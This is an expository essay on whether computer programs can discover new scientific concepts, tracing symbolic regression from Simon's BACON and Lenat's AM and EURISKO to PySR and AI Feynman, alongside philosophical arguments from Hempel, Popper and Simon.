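# Can Machines Find New Scientific Concepts? The Evidence from Automated Law Discovery

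## What counts as a new scientific concept

Automated law discovery is the use of computer programs to find scientific laws in data. It began in the 1970s, largely at Carnegie Mellon University, where the economist and artificial intelligence pioneer Herbert Simon and his colleagues wrote programs that recovered textbook laws of physics and chemistry from tables of measurements. In 1988, Langley and Zytkow, two of Simon's collaborators, defined the task as finding laws that summarise a set of observations. Programs now do this with messier data and have found some formulas that were previously unknown. People still disagree about whether any program has found a new concept, partly because they use "discovery" for achievements of very different sizes.

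### What a program receives and what it returns

A central technique is symbolic regression, which searches for an explicit formula that fits data without fixing the formula's form in advance. Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as a straight line, and adjusts only its numbers. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as finding a function f such that y = f(x₁, …, xₙ), given inputs x₁, …, xₙ and an output y.

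The program receives a table of numbers in which each column is a given variable, a quantity the experimenters chose and supplied. It also receives operators for combining the columns (addition, multiplication, sines, logarithms) and a way of scoring formulas for accuracy and simplicity. It returns one or more formulas. Often these form a Pareto front, the set of formulas for which no other is both simpler and more accurate, and a person picks from it.

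Suppose the table lists each planet's orbital period P, in years, and its average distance d from the Sun, measured in units of the Earth's distance.

| Planet | d | P | P/d | P²/d³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

The ratio of a planet's orbital period P to its distance d from the Sun increases from each planet to the next one out, but P²/d³ is the same for all of them. This is Kepler's third law, published in 1619. A program that tries every product of powers of P and d, with whole-number exponents from −3 to 3, has only 48 candidates. Most of the difficulty is in getting to a table of P and d and deciding to allow products of powers. Bartlett and colleagues call such choices critical because too narrow a set of building blocks can exclude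 the right equation, while too wide a set makes the search intractable or yields complicated formulas that fit the noise.

### Four kinds of novelty

The weakest kind of novelty is a **new formula**, a previously unknown equation that uses only the variables already given. Kepler's third law, published in 1619, is an example. Astronomers already knew about the planets' orbital periods and distances from the sun, and the law related the two without introducing a new concept.

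A **derived quantity** is a new term that someone defines by a formula over given variables and then reuses. The standard example is momentum, which is mass times velocity. Its history shows that even when the variables are given, people can choose the wrong formula. René Descartes held that the total of size times speed stays the same when bodies collide. But when two lumps of clay, each with mass m and speed v, collide head-on and stop, that total drops from 2mv to zero. If speed is replaced by velocity, which has a sign for direction, the total is mv − mv = 0 before the collision and zero afterwards, so it is conserved. A physicist could always write "mass times velocity" instead of "momentum" without losing content, but the term is useful because the same product appears in recoil, collisions and rocket flight.

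A **latent variable** is a quantity that is absent from the data and that someone infers because it explains them. *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, 1981) gives an example. An experimenter joins two blocks, X and Y, with a spring, stretches it, lets go, and measures the initial accelerations. The ratio a_X/a_Y is always the same negative number, −K_XY, for that pair, and other pairs have other constants. She could simply record a constant for every pair, or she could suppose that each block has a property of its own, mass (M), such that M_X·a_X = −M_Y·a_Y. Then K_XY = M_Y/M_X, so K_XZ = K_XY·K_YZ, and once she has tested X against Y and Y against Z, she can predict the ratio for X and Z. For ten blocks, ten masses replace 45 pairwise constants. Mass is not in the data, and she cannot compute a block's mass from its acceleration until she has picked some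 block as the standard.

The same step leads from Kepler's law to Newton's. For a light body circling a heavy one of mass M, Newton's theory gives P²/d³ = 4π²/(GM), where G is the gravitational constant. Kepler's ratio describes a set of orbits, while M is a property of the body at their center, such as the Sun or Jupiter. Astronomers can work out Jupiter's mass from the orbits of its moons. Whole objects can be latent too. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier inferred an unseen planet from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and observers found Neptune in 1846 close to where Le Verrier had predicted.

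A **new framework**, the strongest kind, is a change in which kinds of things and questions a theory admits. Le Verrier also found that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newtonian theory allows. He proposed another unseen body, an approach that had worked for Uranus, but nobody ever found this one, which was named Vulcan. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall tried what amounts to a new formula, and showed that raising the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to 2.00000016 would fit Mercury. In 1915 Albert Einstein accounted for the excess, about 43 seconds of arc per century, without adding a planet or adjusting the exponent. In general relativity, matter curves spacetime, and planets follow the straightest possible paths through it. Newton's representation (the way a theory or program encodes its data, including its coordinates, variables and permitted operations) has a fixed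 space and time in which forces act, so nobody could have asked within it how much mass bends spacetime. A program searching for corrections to Newton's formula would have been far more likely to find Hall's answer than Einstein's.

The four kinds overlap. Simon and colleagues point out that if S stands for P²/d³, then Kepler's third law reads "S is constant", and S is technically a theoretical term. Momentum differs from S mostly in being reused. The order from weak to strong measures only how far a result departs from the vocabulary that came with the data, so a weaker result can matter more than a stronger one, as Kepler's formula has mattered much more than Vulcan.

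### Three questions to ask of a claimed discovery

- Could the program's inputs already express the concept, or did they imply it?
- Does the concept work on phenomena other than those it came from?
- Who recognised that it mattered?

A case from biology shows how these apply. In 2017 Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo ran their symbolic regression program on the biophysicist Xavier Trepat's measurements of cells, which covered shapes, forces and a dozen other characteristics. As Quanta Magazine's *Powerful ‘Machine Scientists’ Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* recounts, the program returned a short equation within minutes. The equation used the cell's size multiplied by how hard its neighbours squeeze it. Its predictions of when a cell would divide were ten times more accurate than those of any equation with a single characteristic.

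Both factors were columns in the table, so a single multiplication could produce the product. The researchers later reached the same answer by testing hundreds of pairs of variables by hand. The product is therefore a new formula, and perhaps a derived quantity if biologists go on to use it elsewhere. But whether the inputs can express a concept is a weak test, because any finite formula can be written in a language that has its symbols. The number of steps between the inputs and the concept is more informative, as is the number of other candidates the same distance away. Inputs can also imply a concept without containing it. A designer who instructs a program to look for quantities that stay constant over time has already supplied the idea of conservation, whatever formula the program returns.

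Mass helps explain phenomena other than the one it was inferred from. A block's mass, once inferred from springs, also predicts how the block behaves in collisions and how strongly the Earth pulls on it. Alai argues in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism* that latent variables produced by programs tend not to explain other phenomena in this way. His example is BACON, a program from Simon's group that postulated electrical conductance to account for differences in current between wires. He objects that a property known only by the effect it is meant to explain resembles the "dormitive virtue" that supposedly makes opium put people to sleep. This objection is strong when a concept is first introduced, but it weakens with each new kind of experiment in which the same value predicts the results.

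Alai notes that BACON also computed numbers from chemical data that match atomic weights, but only people who already knew atomic theory could recognize them as atomic weights. In the cell-division case, the program did find the pattern, as Trepat said. The result was worth publishing because many biologists had expected size alone to determine the outcome, but the program's scoring could not include that expectation.

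### Hempel's argument

Philosophers were arguing about discovery machines before anyone had built one. Karl Popper wrote in 1934 that conceiving a theory neither needs nor allows logical analysis, and that logic applies only when scientists test the theory. Carl Hempel gave a more specific reason to doubt that a machine could make scientific discoveries in the "Scientific Inquiry" chapter of his 1966 textbook, *Philosophy of Natural Science*.

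Hempel observed that scientific theories usually contain terms that do not occur in descriptions of the evidence. Physicists can describe the spectra of gases and the tracks in a cloud chamber without the word "electron". A mechanical rule for deriving atomic theory from such data would therefore have to construct concepts absent from the descriptions of the data, and Hempel thought that no general rule could be expected to do this. His example is the suction pump, which can lift water no more than about 34 feet. Evangelista Torricelli explained the limit by supposing that we live under a sea of air whose weight pushes the water up. Hempel asked what routine could produce the idea of a sea of air from the pump data. The idea also applied beyond pumps. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so a column of it should stand a little under two and a half feet high, which it does. When Blaise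 Pascal's brother-in-law carried a barometer up the Puy-de-Dôme, a mountain in central France, the column fell by more than three inches.

Hempel allowed an exception, which describes a simple form of symbolic regression. Given the length of a copper rod at several temperatures, a mechanical rule can fit a curve to the points. The resulting hypothesis contains no new terms, and it rests on a prior guess that length depends on temperature alone. The same procedure fails for nitrogen in a cylinder with a movable piston if pressure is left out, because the gas can have many volumes at the same temperature.

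The problem starts even earlier, with the choice of which variables to record. In 1844 childbed fever killed 8.2 per cent of the women in one maternity division of the Vienna General Hospital and 2.3 per cent in the division next door. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis considered crowding and diet, changed the position in which women gave birth, and rerouted the priest who walked past the beds ringing a bell. He suspected matter carried on doctors' hands only after a colleague cut his finger during an autopsy and died of a similar illness. He made the students wash in chlorinated lime, and by 1848 the rate in the worse division was 1.27 per cent. Until someone suspected the doctors' hands, nobody had a reason to record whether they were contaminated, and no amount of curve fitting would have made up for the missing data.

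Hempel was right about curve fitting. A program restricted to formulas over given variables cannot produce the idea of a sea of air. His broader claim, that no general mechanical rule can introduce new terms, is weaker because its key step is a rhetorical question rather than a proof. A rule that introduces new terms can be mechanical, such as "If a reading changes with the object, suppose that the object has a property responsible for the change." BACON arrived at conductance by following a rule much like this one. The rule is too narrow to refute Hempel's claim about general rules, but it shows that a program can move from observed to unobserved terms in at least some cases.

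### Simon's reply

In "Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?" (1973), an essay aimed chiefly at Popper, Simon treated finding a law as a kind of problem solving, and problem solving as search. He set a lower standard for a logic of discovery, which did not have to provide a rule that guarantees true theories.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes the scheme that grew from this. A problem space contains every possible configuration in some domain, such as every arrangement of pieces on a chessboard. The search begins in an initial state, operators produce new states from old ones, constraints forbid some moves, and the search ends at a goal state. In the run on Kepler's law that Downes describes in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, the data are periods and distances, and the goal is to find that D³/P² is constant. Trying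 everything would eventually work in a space that small, but in larger ones the program needs heuristics, rules of thumb such as "if two quantities rise together, try their ratio", which usually shorten the search but sometimes mislead it. People can compare heuristics and recommend the ones that work better, which is already enough for a theory of how discovery ought to proceed.

Part of the disagreement is about what "logic" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a narrow sense, formal rules that mechanically derive new ideas from data, from a broad sense, in which "logical" means little more than "rational". Hempel denied that there is a general logic in the narrow sense, while Simon defended one in the broad sense, so both can be right.

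The remaining disagreement is about who sets up the problem space. Simon's evidence in 1973 came from programs that found patterns in simple sequences of symbols, where the space is easy to write down. Simon and colleagues concede that much of science is different. Adams and Le Verrier knew what they were looking for, but Charles Darwin had no goal more specific than finding some way to order the facts of biology and geology, and it is hard to say how anyone before Antoine Lavoisier would have defined the "problem of combustion". Simon and colleagues answer that large discoveries break down into smaller problems, each of which ordinary search can solve. That may be true, but their programs had been shown to work only on the smaller problems.

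Aguilar and Aguirre (2025), in *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?*, make the same point against current systems. They argue that researchers have framed automated discovery as optimising answers to well-defined questions and have left out the creation of new questions, which requires the kind of conceptual change that led Einstein to the relativity of time. A defender of Simon could reply that choosing a problem space is itself a search in a larger space, but someone would still have to supply that larger space, its operators and a test for success. Simon's argument establishes that rules can guide a search within a given space, but it gives much less reason to think that the same rules could build the space for a new framework.

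### What rediscovery can and cannot show

Most of the evidence on both sides comes from rediscovery tests, in which a system must recover a result that the testers already know. These tests are practical because anyone can see at once whether a program has found one of Kepler's laws, whereas a new law may take years to confirm. Testers can also add noise to the data or remove a column to see where the program fails. Simon's *The Scientist as Problem Solver* makes the more ambitious claim that if a program starts from conditions like those the historical scientist faced and arrives at the same law, its processes are sufficient for that discovery.

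A test in which a program rediscovers a known law may not reproduce the conditions of the original discovery, because a designer who knows the answer can unintentionally supply the right variables, operators, data cleaning and stopping rule. Quanta Magazine describes decades of coaxing programs to find textbook laws in clean data arranged to make the patterns obvious. Kepler began with Tycho Brahe's records of where planets appeared in the sky. Nobody had measured the planets' distances from the Sun directly; astronomers worked out the proportions from Copernicus's model. A table that lists each planet's period (P) and distance from the Sun (d) gives the program the results of that work.

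Simon (1995), in *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, reports that 4 of 14 students found Kepler's third law when they received two columns of numbers without labels. Simon took this as evidence that discovery needs only ordinary problem solving. It is also evidence that little astronomy remains to be done once the two columns have been put side by side.

Alai goes further and holds that finding what is already known is not discovery at all. That is a fair point about the word "discovery", but it undervalues rediscovery as evidence. A program that reached a known law with no help from its designers would have shown the same ability as one that reached it first. It is hard to show that there was no help, especially with language models, because their training text may contain the law itself, a problem known as contamination. Simon himself acknowledged in 1995 that new discoveries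 by programs were still rare.

Testers can close some of the gaps between rediscovery and original discovery by mixing the useful columns with irrelevant ones, starting from raw measurements, or freezing the program before a second team picks the laws. It is harder to remove the advantage a program gets from being tested on phenomena already known to have a short law. Kepler spent years on egg-shaped orbits before he tried the ellipse, and he could not know in advance that a short law existed.

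## Early discovery programs that defined new terms

In the late 1970s, two groups of programs went beyond fitting curves by defining their own terms. Simon, Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Zytkow developed BACON, which worked from tables of measurements. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote AM and then EURISKO, which started from mathematics. Bartlett and colleagues list BACON and AM among the predecessors of modern formula search.

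### BACON's three rules

BACON is a series of programs rather than a single one. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give three rules for finding a law that relates two quantities:

- If X rises as Y rises, define the ratio X/Y and compute its values.
- If X rises as Y falls, define the product XY and compute its values.
- If X is nearly constant, state the law that X always has that value.

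BACON treats the terms it defines exactly like measured ones, so it can apply its rules to terms that those rules produced. One example is Kepler's third law, where D is again a planet's distance from the Sun and P is its period.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

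D and P rise together, so the first rule defines D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the second rule multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the second rule multiplies those and gets D³/P². Its values are nearly constant, so the third rule gives the law. None of the rules refers to squares or cubes. The rules also permit unhelpful steps, such as defining D²/P² because D²/P and P rise together.

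The first version of BACON used invented planetary data. Heeffer notes in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that its planets A, B and C had distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, numbers that the BACON team admitted to contriving. He adds that many other formulas fit the same three points, such as P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5, and suspects that the team set up the rules to find Kepler's law. The rules do have an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well, because they build only products and ratios. The bias is sensible here, because a quadratic has three adjustable numbers and can pass through any three points at different distances, and this one gives a negative period for Mercury, at a distance of 0.387.

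A later version, BACON.3, took as input the planets' real distances (D) and their angles at different times. It found that each planet's angle increases linearly with time, defined the slope s as a new term, and found that D³s² = 0.971 for every planet. For the Earth, s is 0.986, its motion in degrees per day, so BACON.3 had constructed its own measure of orbital speed instead of being given the period. But the angles were those an observer on the Sun would see. Heeffer found no such table in the book in which Kepler published the law, and drawing one up requires already placing the Sun at the centre.

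For laws with more than two variables, BACON varies one quantity at a time and then treats the coefficients of each law it finds as data for the next. *Data-Driven and Expectation-Driven Discovery of Empirical Laws* (Langley, Bradshaw and Simon, 1982) shows this with the gas law. At a fixed temperature and quantity of gas, BACON.5 finds that 1/V = aP, where V is volume and P is now pressure. It then finds that 1/a is a linear function of temperature, and finally that both coefficients of that line are proportional to the quantity of gas. The ratio of the two coefficients is 273, which a physicist recognises as the number of degrees Celsius between absolute zero and the freezing point of water, but which BACON treated as just another coefficient.

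### Numbers attached to objects

Ratios and products need numbers to work on, and some columns contain only names. In one of the experiments that Langley and colleagues describe, the program knows which battery and which wire are in a circuit, but has no measurement of either. It sees only the current:

| | Wire X | Wire Y | Wire Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery A | 3.4763 | 4.8763 | 3.0590 |
| Battery B | 3.9781 | 5.5803 | 3.5007 |
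| Battery C | 5.5629 | 7.8034 | 4.8952 |

With battery A, the current varies from wire to wire. BACON.5 postulates an "intrinsic property" of each wire and sets its value equal to the wire's current with battery A. People call this property conductance, the inverse of resistance. At this point it explains nothing, because the program has only renamed the currents. But when battery B replaces A, every current is 1.1444 times the wire's value, and with battery C the multiplier is 1.6003. The program assigns these multipliers to the batteries as a second property, which people call voltage.

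It is easy to count how much of this is more than relabelling. Three of the nine currents define the wires' numbers, and one more for each of batteries B and C fixes its multiplier. The other four could have come out wrong, and they did not. (They could hardly have done so here, since the researchers had calculated all nine currents from Ohm's law and then withheld the voltages and resistances.)

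Specific heat is a richer case. A kilogram of mercury at 100°C, poured into a kilogram of water at 20°C, warms the water to only about 22.6°C. Around 1760 the Scottish chemist Joseph Black explained such results by giving each substance a number c, its specific heat, so that the final temperature is an average of the starting temperatures t₁ and t₂, weighted by mass times specific heat:

f = (c₁m₁t₁ + c₂m₂t₂) / (c₁m₁ + c₂m₂)

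BACON first mixes water with water and finds how the masses and temperatures affect the result. When it changes the second liquid, three coefficients in its formula change. It uses one of the three to assign each liquid a number. The other two coefficients turn out to depend linearly on the same number, although the definition doesn't guarantee this. The numbers still work when the first liquid changes, so BACON drops the condition that it be water.

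Conductance and specific heat are very simple latent variables. BACON's rule fixes in advance that a new term will be a number assigned to a named object, and the experimenters supplied the names, which identified the trials that shared a wire. Langley and Zytkow also note that one can eliminate every such term, for example by replacing "the conductance of wire X" with "the current through wire X with battery A". They count this as a virtue because it keeps the laws testable. The terms still qualify as latent variables, since one can rewrite mass in the same way once a standard block exists.

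Conductance predicts results for new combinations of wire and battery, so Alai's complaint that it resembles a "dormitive virtue" is too harsh. The more serious limit is that these are all experiments of one kind. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983), in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, report that Black had no independent way to predict a specific heat either. Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit provided one in 1819, when they showed that specific heats are roughly inversely proportional to atomic weights. BACON defined specific heat, as Black had, but it had no means of finding Dulong and Petit's relation, which required someone to connect mixing experiments with chemistry.

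BACON's results in chemistry stop at a similar point. BACON.5 has a rule that checks whether the values of a new property share a common divisor. The weights of hydrogen that go into a given volume of water vapour, ammonia and ethylene are 0.0892, 0.1338 and 0.0892, which are 2, 3 and 2 times 0.0446. The divisor is 0.715 for oxygen compounds and 0.625 for nitrogen compounds, about 16 and 14 times the hydrogen figure. These are the atomic weights that Alai mentions, and the small whole numbers represent numbers of atoms. BACON.5 could not treat a common divisor as evidence that matter comes in units, though Langley and colleagues suggest that a future program might.

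Zytkow's FAHRENHEIT, a successor to BACON, defined terms for the limits within which a law holds. For 0.1 kg of water at temperature T_w mixed with 5 kg of mercury, it found that Black's law holds only when the mercury's initial temperature is between −0.6T_w and 160 − 0.6T_w. At these limits the mixture would reach 0°C and 100°C, so FAHRENHEIT had located the freezing and boiling points of water, although it had no concept of either.

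### Who chose the data

The best-known objection to BACON is that people had done the hard part before the program started. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argue that Kepler had many kinds of data, open to many interpretations, and that giving a program two tidy columns amounts to "20-20 hindsight". They also argue that, even in principle, a separate module could not supply the table for BACON to work on, because what a person regards as relevant depends on the ideas that person is trying out, and those ideas change in turn with what the person notices.

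The law of refraction supports them. It states that when light passes from one medium to another, the sines of the angles of incidence and refraction are in a constant ratio. BACON.4 had no rule for trying sines, so the BACON team told it to look at them. BACON.5 instead received the lengths of two sides of a triangle, whose ratio is the sine. Heeffer compared these inputs with the data available historically. For centuries the main authority was a set of tables by the second-century astronomer Ptolemy. As the angle of incidence rises in steps of ten degrees, Ptolemy's angle in water rises by 7.5 degrees, then 7, then 6.5, with each increase half a degree smaller than the last. A program working from these figures would have found the wrong law, because a quadratic formula fits them perfectly. Someone had probably smoothed them to follow an arithmetical pattern.

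Langley and colleagues concede that BACON.5 represents a battery, a wire and a current but not the fact that the wire must touch the battery, and that it succeeds only with variables that people have "carefully selected". Its speed also depended heavily on the assumptions it was given. With its basic rules alone, BACON.5 needed 8,433 seconds to find Black's law. Rules that carried over the form of earlier laws and reduced the number of measurements cut this to 2,200 seconds. A single further assumption, that two objects of the same kind should enter a law in the same way, cut it to 23 seconds.

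BACON's developers respond that they had claimed less than the critics supposed. Bradshaw and colleagues state that gathering data and inventing instruments are separate parts of discovery, and that they are studying the path from data to laws. Langley and Zytkow grant that BACON does not follow the historical scientists' steps, and claim only that it can reach the same laws. Some historical scientists also started with existing data. In 1884 Johann Balmer, a Swiss geometry teacher, heard a lecture that mentioned the wavelengths of the four known lines in hydrogen's spectrum. He found a formula for them that correctly predicted further lines, about thirty years before Niels Bohr had a theory to explain it. Black also worked from existing measurements, which had been in a standard textbook for decades and which other chemists had read without finding the law.

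Balmer's case is good evidence that the two stages can happen separately. Black's case is more mixed evidence. He insisted on distinguishing the quantity of heat in a body from its intensity, which his predecessors had treated as the same thing. Bradshaw and colleagues show that if a program starts with that distinction and the assumption that heat is conserved, almost no search remains. BACON found the law without either, but it used experiments that varied one factor at a time. The objection therefore defeats the claim that BACON explains how Kepler or the discoverers of the sine law made their discoveries, but not the narrower result that a few general rules can lead from a good table of data to a law and to a property missing from the table.

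### AM and the route to numbers

Lenat gave AM about 100 elementary concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and about 250 heuristics, rather than a table of data. Each concept was a record with slots for information such as its definition, examples and generalisations. The heuristics generated tasks, such as filling an empty slot or making a new concept from an old one, and AM worked through these in order of an "interestingness" score. A task scored higher if several heuristics had generated it. Lenat (1977) reports in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that in an hour AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, including the natural numbers, and theorems such as the unique factorisation of numbers into primes.

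The definitions were short pieces of code in LISP, a programming language built around lists, and AM made new concepts largely by altering that code. For example, two lists can be defined as equal if their first items are equal and the rest of the lists are equal. Removing the test on the first items changes the concept from equality to "same size", because the remaining definition is true of any two lists of the same length.

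Haase (1986), who was rebuilding EURISKO at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the next step in *Discovery Systems*. A heuristic called CANONIZE searched for a way to transform lists so that any two of the same size would become equal, and found that replacing every item with the symbol T did this. Any list of three items becomes T, T, T, so the transformed lists behave like tally marks. AM marked the class of transformed lists as interesting because of where it came from, and Lenat renamed it "numbers".

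From there AM reached multiplication, divisors and primes. Another heuristic restricted an interesting operation to an interesting class of objects. AM applied it to addition and primes and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Haase is unimpressed that AM found multiplication and the divisors operation, because they were only one and five alterations away from its starting definitions and an exhaustive search would have found both. He gives more weight to the definition of numbers and to AM's singling out of primes, because the later results depended on them. AM also produced a lot of junk, such as an operation that tested whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, true or false, into a third.

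Tally marks are a stronger result than D³/P², since AM's starting concepts did not include number and much of what followed used it. But the result depended heavily on CANONIZE, which was less general than it sounds. According to Haase, it recognised only a handful of ways in which lists can count as equivalent. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna had raised the wider problem in "AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology" (1984), arguing that AM's techniques remained obscure despite its impressive performance, and that Lenat's written account did not match the program closely enough for others to build on. This is a criticism of the evidence more than the results, because the output does not show how much the program contributed if nobody can tell which heuristics were general and which Lenat had shaped to fit a particular step.

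### Why AM stalled

AM eventually stopped producing good ideas. Lenat first blamed the heuristics, which suited sets and lists and did not improve when AM moved on to numbers. The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics too. Lenat and Brown report in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that this was much harder than expected, and that they learned from the difficulty why AM had worked.

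Lenat explains in *EURISKO* that LISP has deep ties to mathematics, so a small random change to the LISP definition of a useful mathematical concept often yields another useful one. Heuristics have no such ties to LISP. When the program made the same changes to a heuristic written as a single block of code, the new rule was almost always useless, and often worse than useless. AM's high hit rate therefore came from its representation, which its designer had chosen.

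Lenat built EURISKO to try to fix this. He split each heuristic into dozens of slots for its conditions, actions and other properties, so that a small change to one slot would usually produce a rule that made sense. The slots were themselves records that EURISKO could examine and add to. Inventing new kinds of slot was one of its eight areas of work, along with number theory, the design of naval fleets for a game, and three-dimensional computer chips. Lenat reports that the program found some powerful new concepts and heuristics. He also says that the language had come to suit its subject "partly by design and partly by evolution". He had stored EURISKO's control procedure as data so that the program could rewrite it, but this flexibility went unused because every attempt produced bugs.

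A similar objection applies to BACON, because Lenat chose a language in which good concepts were a few edits away, much as BACON's designers chose data columns in which a law was a few steps away. EURISKO differed in that it could change part of its own representation, but only within a scheme that Lenat had built and kept adjusting.

Haase accepts Lenat and Brown's account and adds a second cause. A program that builds on its own concepts needs rules that apply to whatever those rules produce. CANONIZE worked on lists and helped to create numbers, but it could not operate on numbers. BACON did not have this problem because every term it defined was another column of numbers, which it could use in further ratios and products. This also meant that it could not define a set, a particle or a process.

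## Searching for formulas over given variables

BACON combined columns of data by three rules that produce only products and ratios, so its developers had to instruct it to use sines. Modern symbolic regression instead searches a much wider range of formulas, built from operators the user chooses. Researchers have tested such programs on hundreds of known equations, so we can say fairly precisely what they can do once people have chosen the variables.

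### Formulas as trees

Most of these programs store a formula as a tree. In (x + y) × z, the multiplication is at the top with two branches below it. One leads to z and the other to an addition, which branches again to x and y. This tree has five nodes, and the number of nodes is a common measure of a formula's complexity. Trees are convenient because every branch is itself a formula, so a program can replace one branch with another and still have a formula.

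The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length. An alphabet of s symbols gives sⁿ strings of length n (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2020, *AI Feynman*). With 15 symbols, a computer that checks a million strings a second needs about a week to try every string of length 10 and about ten billion years for length 20. Known laws can be longer than that. The longest formula in a standard test set has 40 nodes when written as a tree, and even if the tree's shape is given, there are about 1.4 × 10³² ways to label it (Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues, 2026, *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*).

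Unknown constants make the search even harder, because a constant can take any value, so there are infinitely many candidate formulas. In 2022 Marco Virgolin and Solon Pissis proved that symbolic regression is NP-hard, so nobody should expect any method to be fast on every problem. Programs have to rely on assumptions about what laws tend to look like, and they differ mostly in those assumptions.

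### Evolving formulas with PySR

One guess is that a good formula often resembles a slightly worse one. Evolutionary programs use this by keeping a population of formulas, changing them at random and favouring those that fit better. A widely used example is PySR, a free program by the astrophysicist Miles Cranmer. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, gives a version that starts with 40 separate populations, each containing 1,000 random three-node formulas such as 3.2 + x. Every population then goes repeatedly through the same loop:

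1. **Evolve.** The program picks a few formulas at random and usually selects the best of them. It copies the winner and changes the copy, for example by replacing one operator with another, or it takes the top two and swaps branches between them. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population instead of the worst, which keeps an early success from taking over. This happens many times before the next step.
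2. **Simplify.** The program rewrites formulas in shorter equivalent forms. It does so only occasionally, because the path to a good formula can pass through a pointless one. For example, x·x − x·x is just zero, but one more change turns it into x·x − x·y.
3. **Optimise.** A standard numerical method adjusts the constants in each formula. Without this step, a formula with the right shape and the wrong constants would score badly and probably disappear.

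After each pass, a few formulas move between populations. PySR also penalises formula sizes that have become common, so it keeps trying both short and long formulas. Throughout the search, it records the most accurate formula it has seen at each size. The recorded formulas that no shorter formula beats on accuracy form the Pareto front.

Take the four planets from the earlier table of distances d and periods P, and allow only multiplication, square roots and constants. The front begins like this:

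| Formula for P | Nodes | Earth's period | Jupiter's period |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1 | 1.00 | 5.20 |
| 2.15·d | 3 | 2.15 | 11.19 |
| d·√d | 4 | 1.00 | 11.87 |
| (measured) | | 1.00 | 11.86 |

The next improvement, 0.9993·d·√d, needs six nodes and changes Jupiter's period by less than 0.1%. Most people would stop at d·√d, which is Kepler's third law.

That choice depends on what counts as simple, and PySR lets users set the complexity of each operator. Cranmer points out that a formula with a dilogarithm, a special function common in particle physics, may look ordinary to a particle physicist but very strange to someone who studies fluids. The user's idea of simplicity therefore becomes part of the program's inductive bias.

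### How AI Feynman divides a problem

Udrescu and Tegmark, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, guessed instead that formulas in physics tend to have matching units on both sides, contain polynomials of low degree, stay the same when their inputs shift in certain ways, and split into parts that share no variables. Their program, AI Feynman, has a module for each property and uses these modules to break a large problem into smaller ones.

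Their main example is Newton's law of gravitation. The table lists the force F between two bodies and nine inputs: the gravitational constant G, two masses and three coordinates for each body. The program has to find

F = Gm₁m₂ / [(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²].

The program first uses **dimensional analysis**. It receives the units of every column and combines the columns into quantities without units. The nine inputs become six ratios, which are a = m₂/m₁, b = x₂/x₁, and the other four coordinates each divided by x₁. The output becomes F divided by Gm₁²/x₁².

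The program next tries **polynomial fitting**, using polynomials up to degree four. This fails here because most of the variables are in the denominator. **Brute-force search** then tries every formula in order of length until one fits or time runs out, but this formula is still too long to be found in time.

The program now trains a **neural network** to predict the output from the six ratios, because testing for a symmetry requires estimates of the force at points that are not in the table. For example, the program checks what happens if both bodies move the same distance in the y direction. The network's prediction doesn't change, so the force depends on the two y-coordinates only through their difference, and the program replaces them with a single variable, g = (y₂ − y₁)/x₁. The same test on the z-coordinates gives h = (z₂ − z₁)/x₁, leaving four inputs instead of six.

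The network also allows a test for separability. If a function f(u, v) is a product of one part that depends on u and another that depends on v, then

f(u, v) · f(u₀, v₀) = f(u, v₀) · f(u₀, v)

for any fixed values u₀ and v₀. The gravitation problem passes this test with a on one side and b, g and h on the other, so it splits into two smaller problems.

The last step is **recursion**. The program treats each smaller problem as new and starts again from the first step. The solution to the first is a. For the second, the program tries inverting the output, and polynomial fitting then finds (b − 1)² + g² + h². Combining the two results and multiplying by Gm₁²/x₁² gives Newton's law.

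All this took about 100 minutes. The program solved many simpler equations with ten rows of data, but for this one it needed a million and tolerated random errors of only about one part in 100,000.

Udrescu and Tegmark tested AI Feynman on 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. It found all of them, while Eureqa, a commercial evolutionary program based on work by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson, found 71. Udrescu and Tegmark had adjusted AI Feynman to do well on these 100, so the fairer comparison is on 20 harder equations that they chose after finalizing its settings. AI Feynman solved 90 per cent of those and Eureqa 15 per cent.

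One of the two failures was a formula from an electromagnetism textbook. Brute-force search would have taken about 100 times the age of the universe to find it, in large part because the program needed seven symbols to write 4π. With units that remove the 4π and one extra symbol for squaring, the search would have been quick. Results were also worse on equations that people had made up by combining functions arbitrarily. AI Feynman solved 66.7 per cent of these and Eureqa solved 48.9 per cent. Udrescu and Tegmark attributed the decline to the equations' lack of symmetries and separable parts.

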